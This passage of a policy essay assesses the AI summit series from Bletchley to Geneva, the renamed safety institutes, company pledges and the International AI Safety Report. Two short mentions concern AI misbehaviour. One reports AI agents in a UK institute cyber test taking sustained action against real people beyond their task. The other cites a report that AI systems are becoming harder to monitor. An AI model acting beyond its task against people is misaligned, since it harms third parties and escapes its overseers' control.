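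None of the three names includes the word "safety" any longer. Britain's body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

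The network's new name describes its work fairly well. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first guidance on best practice, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. After twenty months, the network had reached the second stage of Haydn Belfield's plan for an international agency, in which governments pool their testing methods.

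The American body looks weaker. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the body's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the body's independence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released the text by September. Without the text, outsiders can't judge what the companies have agreed to.

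Britain's institute still tests models before release, but companies decide whether to submit them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

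During one of the institute's cyber tests that summer, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The AI Security Institute still had some access. It tested a version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the institute published on 2 December, draws on its pre-release testing to warn that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Few governments could have produced that finding in 2023. But a safety institute that depends on voluntary access may lose it when a company is in a hurry, or when relations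 between governments and companies change.

### The International AI Safety Report

Of the three outcomes, the scientific report depended most on the summits. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, along with an international advisory panel. An interim version by Bengio, Privitera and colleagues came out just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit.

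CSIS described the original commission as a report in two parts, but the project continued beyond those with shorter updates, including one in November 2025, and a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. Scientists might have organised a similar review without the summits, but probably not one that so many governments had asked for.

At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU resolved to work together on future reports of this kind. The leaders of the smaller group went further, saying they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". China signed neither text, although it had endorsed the Bletchley agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but it left office the month the first full report appeared.

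Those statements show that governments wanted the report, not that they use it. Better evidence of use would be a law, a regulator's decision or a change in a testing programme that a government attributed to the report's findings. The ministers' statement doesn't meet that standard. The ministers noted the interim report and named risks from weapons and loss of human oversight, but the Bletchley signatories had worried about biotechnology and control before the report existed.

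The report does at least include criticism of what the summits produced. The November 2025 update noted that many of the measures in company frameworks were voluntary, and that the frameworks often failed to link a model's capabilities to the real-world harm it could do. The 2026 edition's references include METR's comparison of the frameworks and SaferAI's scoring of them. Governments that want to know how the Seoul pledges are going can find much of the critical evidence through a report they commissioned.

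## Paris and New Delhi: whether the series lost momentum

### What GovAI wanted from Paris

A month before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues at GovAI set three tests for it. Participants should secure the future of the series by agreeing on a focus, a schedule and a clearer way of choosing hosts. Senior people from the United States and China should take part, and China should rejoin the shared commitments after staying out of the Seoul Declaration. Governments and companies should also show progress on what they had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. Dennis and colleagues thought that locking in old commitments might matter more than strengthening them.

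They also wanted more companies, especially Chinese ones, to sign the Seoul pledges, and existing signatories to update the summit on their safety frameworks. They hoped governments would renew their support for the International AI Safety Report and that the safety institutes would announce new joint projects. Supporters of the summits wrote all this down beforehand, so it is a fairer standard than one critics chose afterwards.

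In *The AI Summit Series*, another GovAI article from before Paris, Lucia Velasco worried mainly that the summits' agenda was becoming too broad. Velasco, who is also the lead author of the Oxford memo, pointed out that Bletchley had dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris would have five workstreams on subjects as far apart as the future of work and global governance. She granted that a wide agenda brings attention to neglected issues. But she expected leaders, who already have the G7, the G20 and several other meetings to attend, to skip a summit that offered nothing distinct. Those who did come couldn't engage deeply with five workstreams. Hosts would find it harder to build on each other's work, and promises on unrelated topics would become difficult to track as they accumulated.

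Velasco wanted a forum that focuses mainly on advanced AI, includes companies and civil society, and ties its agenda to the work of the safety institutes. She argued that the Seoul pledges could not have come out of a meeting for governments, such as the G7.

### How Paris did

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the earlier declaration at the Bletchley summit did not sign: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

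The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". They did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control, the International AI Safety Report or the safety institutes. They gave much more space to energy use, jobs and the digital divide.

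The Paris summit did little to secure the series' future. India, which co-chaired it, became the next host, but the participants did not agree on a schedule or method for choosing later hosts. Their list of events for following up on their commitments included a summit in Kigali and China's World AI Conference, but not the summit in India.

Attendance at Paris was better. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists the US vice president, JD Vance, and a Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, among the participants. China also signed the joint text, as GovAI had hoped it would, though the text no longer included the safety commitments China had avoided at Seoul.

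The US refusal to sign had little to do with the weak language on safety. In *The Paris Summit*, a European Policy Centre commentary, Torchio (2025) reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact and a role for the UN. The final text left out existential risk but kept the other two. Many observers suspected that the Americans also objected to the wording on diversity and inclusion.

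Britain's stated reason was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. Some defenders of the summits took this as loyalty to Bletchley, while others thought Britain was staying close to Washington.

The companies did better than the French government on past commitments. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, applauded new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in the run-up to the summit. But in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he also pointed out that Mistral, France's leading developer, had published nothing, and that nobody seemed to care. The official programme had no session for companies to report on their frameworks, and the French government did not ask who had met the Seoul deadline when it arrived.

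The organisers treated the scientific report similarly. About 100 experts had worked on it, and France was among its backers. In Paris its authors presented it at a side event, while banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Dennis and colleagues had wrongly expected safety to remain a core part of the summit, under the heading of "trust".

### Verdicts on Paris

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that President Macron had turned a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and concludes that the age of non-binding commitments must end. Paris doesn't support that conclusion well, because the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul were also non-binding and did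 deal with severe risks. The difference in Paris was the host, and the real weakness the summit exposed was that nothing obliged a new host to continue the work of previous ones.

Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain hadn't signed what he considered a collection of platitudes. He thought the French government had abandoned the main job of a summit, which is to help governments understand where AI is going and tell companies what they expect. But he warned against concluding that concern about safety was over, because opinion on AI had changed every year since 2022 and would probably change again.

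In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk, but they saw a year's progress in the technical and governance research presented at side events. They also hoped that Britain's refusal to sign meant it would defend the Bletchley legacy, perhaps together with the EU. The side events show that researchers were still working on the problem, but researchers can meet without a summit. The summits were valuable because they put this work in front of ministers.

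Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was disappointed by the Paris summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk rather than just deprioritising it, and that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations on safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast governments' priorities were changing.

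Tasioulas, Cofone and Green at Oxford were more favourable. In *The Paris AI Summit*, they welcomed the turn away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation, and attributed Britain's refusal to its alignment with the United States and its preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted", which makes their welcome look a little generous. They were mostly judging the text, which does cover those subjects, while he was describing the event. Even so, dropping the catastrophic risks doesn't seem to have brought much serious attention to present harms.

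### How New Delhi did

India organised its summit around people, planet and progress. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe the series as moving from safety to impact. The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, access to computing resources and AI for science. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". In a section on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of suitable policy frameworks.

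The latest official list of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Earlier counts were lower because governments kept joining after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsers on 21 February and three more by the 24th. The heads of government had little to negotiate when they met, since a draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text.

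The series' future was more secure after New Delhi than after Paris. Dennis and colleagues had asked for hosts to be known two summits ahead, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were now due to host the next two. They had also asked for a clear focus, which the series still lacks.

The United States and China endorsed the declaration, but they sent less senior people than they had to Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, led the American delegation. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's, and China had sent an official of the same rank to Bletchley. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found China's participation noticeably more muted than in Paris. It added that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year, so the smaller delegation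 may not mean much.

The American endorsement is harder to interpret. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled with approval that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration might nevertheless be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, which would be good news for defenders of summit declarations. A simpler explanation is that endorsing a harmless text was an easy courtesy to a new partner. At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as a sign of much warmer relations.

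Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration casts doubt on its reason for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi text has nothing on national security and is no clearer about global governance. If those gaps had been the obstacle, Britain should have refused again. Aligning with the United States explains both decisions better, and it undercuts Campos and Touzet's hope that Britain was defending Bletchley.

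Companies did make new promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Indian developers such as Sarvam signed alongside global ones. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that the companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, meant to help governments study its effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Both commitments could be useful, especially to countries whose languages developers have neglected. But neither deals with severe risks, and IAPS called the new commitments a retreat from Seoul.

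Writers at Brookings were less gloomy. They found the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" but thought safety was persisting as practical work on testing and standards. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the scientific report there, and several civil society groups held discussions on evaluation. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), also at Brookings, were more critical of who got a hearing. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, they relay complaints of corporate capture and of civil society being physically shut out. If those complaints are right, the series was losing another of the features that Velasco wanted to preserve.

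Velasco expected top people to lose interest as the agenda widened, but more than 20 heads of state came to New Delhi, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. They had other reasons to come, since the Indian government announced over $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges. Velasco also worried that a broad summit would achieve less on any one subject, and so far she looks right. At the summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body like the IAEA, which is roughly what Haydn Belfield hopes the summits will lead to, but the governments' declaration contained no step in that direction.

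### Whether governments traded safety for signatures

The number of signatories rose as the content on severe risks shrank:

| Text | Countries | Strongest wording on AI risk or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, later 29 | Frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Models could help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight |
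| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Earlier summits were essential to cooperation on AI safety |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Security in AI systems is important |

Much of the growth in signatories since Bletchley reflects longer guest lists. Every country represented at Bletchley signed, so the number there could not have been higher. France invited about 90 countries to the Paris summit, and over 100 countries sent delegates to New Delhi.

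A better test is to follow the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration. Only 22 of them signed in Paris, even though that text was much weaker on safety, so weak safety language was not enough to keep the group together. In New Delhi 26 signed, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Between Paris and New Delhi, the drafters also removed the references to the UN, human rights and gender equality, and the text that the United States finally accepted was weaker on almost everything.

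The larger membership probably changed the agenda without any bargaining. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A host who invites a hundred governments should expect them to ask for skills and computing power. Poorer countries have good reason to want both, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself had asked for more of those countries to be included.

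Still, the result counts against the idea that shared words about risk lead to stronger agreements. Governments have stopped repeating the Bletchley wording. The New Delhi signatures are also very weak evidence of what governments believe, given that Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all endorsed the same text.

### The Oxford plan

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had proposed splitting the summits into two tracks to achieve both breadth and depth. One track would deal with the governance of advanced AI and include a core group of countries, chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, expertise and jurisdiction over leading developers. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The other track would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public interest.

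The rest of the plan is meant to stop each host from starting afresh:

- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, an arrangement known as a troika, and work from a roadmap covering several years.
- A small core staff would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host added its own team. The memo calls this a semi-permanent secretariat.
- Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises and prepare new ones.
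- Core members would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, with the role rotating between regions where possible.

The memo's proposals would have fixed some of what went wrong in Paris. A standing staff could have put the companies' frameworks on the programme, and participants at an interim meeting could have asked Mistral where its framework was. But the memo would leave each host with final authority over the summit's deliverables, so a French government uninterested in frontier risk could still have published much the same statement. The core group would also resemble the club of wealthy AI countries that Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about in 2023, and it could not form without American and Chinese consent.

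Defenders of the early summits disagree about whether the Indian summit should return to Bletchley's goals. Campos and Touzet supported a summit with two tracks and suggested a new forum if those failed. They cited as a precedent the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against steering the summit back towards Bletchley's goals, or combining extreme risks with economic growth and social harms in one event. He expected confusion, friction between the communities involved and watered-down results. He preferred separate channels for frontier safety, starting with the British and American institutes and expanding to their allies, and he thought Washington would accept a narrow focus more easily.

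The results of the New Delhi summit were watered down, as he predicted. But his alternative has a drawback: China is not in the network of safety institutes he wanted to build on.

In July 2026, Velasco and thirteen co-authors, including Bengio, published an update to the Oxford memo. They credit the Paris and New Delhi summits with growing participation and welcome the naming of hosts through 2028. But they find that informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat still limit the series' long-term impact on policy. They again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Eighteen months after the original memo, governments had adopted little of it beyond choosing hosts earlier.

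### Geneva and the UN dialogue

The theme of the June 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of achieving the summit's aims. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. It also says the aim is to develop initiatives that last beyond the summit.

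The plans improve on New Delhi by bringing safety back into the official priorities. But "safe use" is a different subject from whether developers can control their most capable models, and the Swiss announcements of August 2026 mention neither frontier AI nor the Seoul pledges. BAKOM writes that the framework can accommodate new developments, so there is still room to add both subjects. A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. These events could partly serve the purpose of the Oxford group's interim meetings if somebody used them to review old promises. For now, a nonprofit has volunteered to do that review. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Partnership on AI undertakes to track progress on past and future summit commitments.

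By then the series will have more competition. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, in the same Geneva exhibition centre that will host the summit. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN also has its own 40-member scientific panel, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. China is setting up another rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish it. GovAI's point that China had no other forum outside the UN where it felt like a founder is therefore out of date.

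The UN dialogue could complement the summits if each did what it is better at. The UN can claim to speak for nearly every country, and its agenda already includes capacity-building, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. Leaving those topics to the UN would free the summits to return to frontier AI, as Velasco wanted. Dennis and colleagues doubted that the UN was suited to negotiating detailed technical agreements between major powers. The first dialogue did little to ease that doubt, since the United States sent only a working-level official and some participants in a later expert discussion found the talks abstract, as Tanner and colleagues report.

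But if the Swiss keep a broad agenda, the summit and the UN dialogue will overlap heavily. The second UN session is due in New York in May 2027, weeks before the Geneva summit, and ministers may see little reason to attend both. The competition might not last, because the General Assembly has so far mandated no further sessions of the dialogue after that one.
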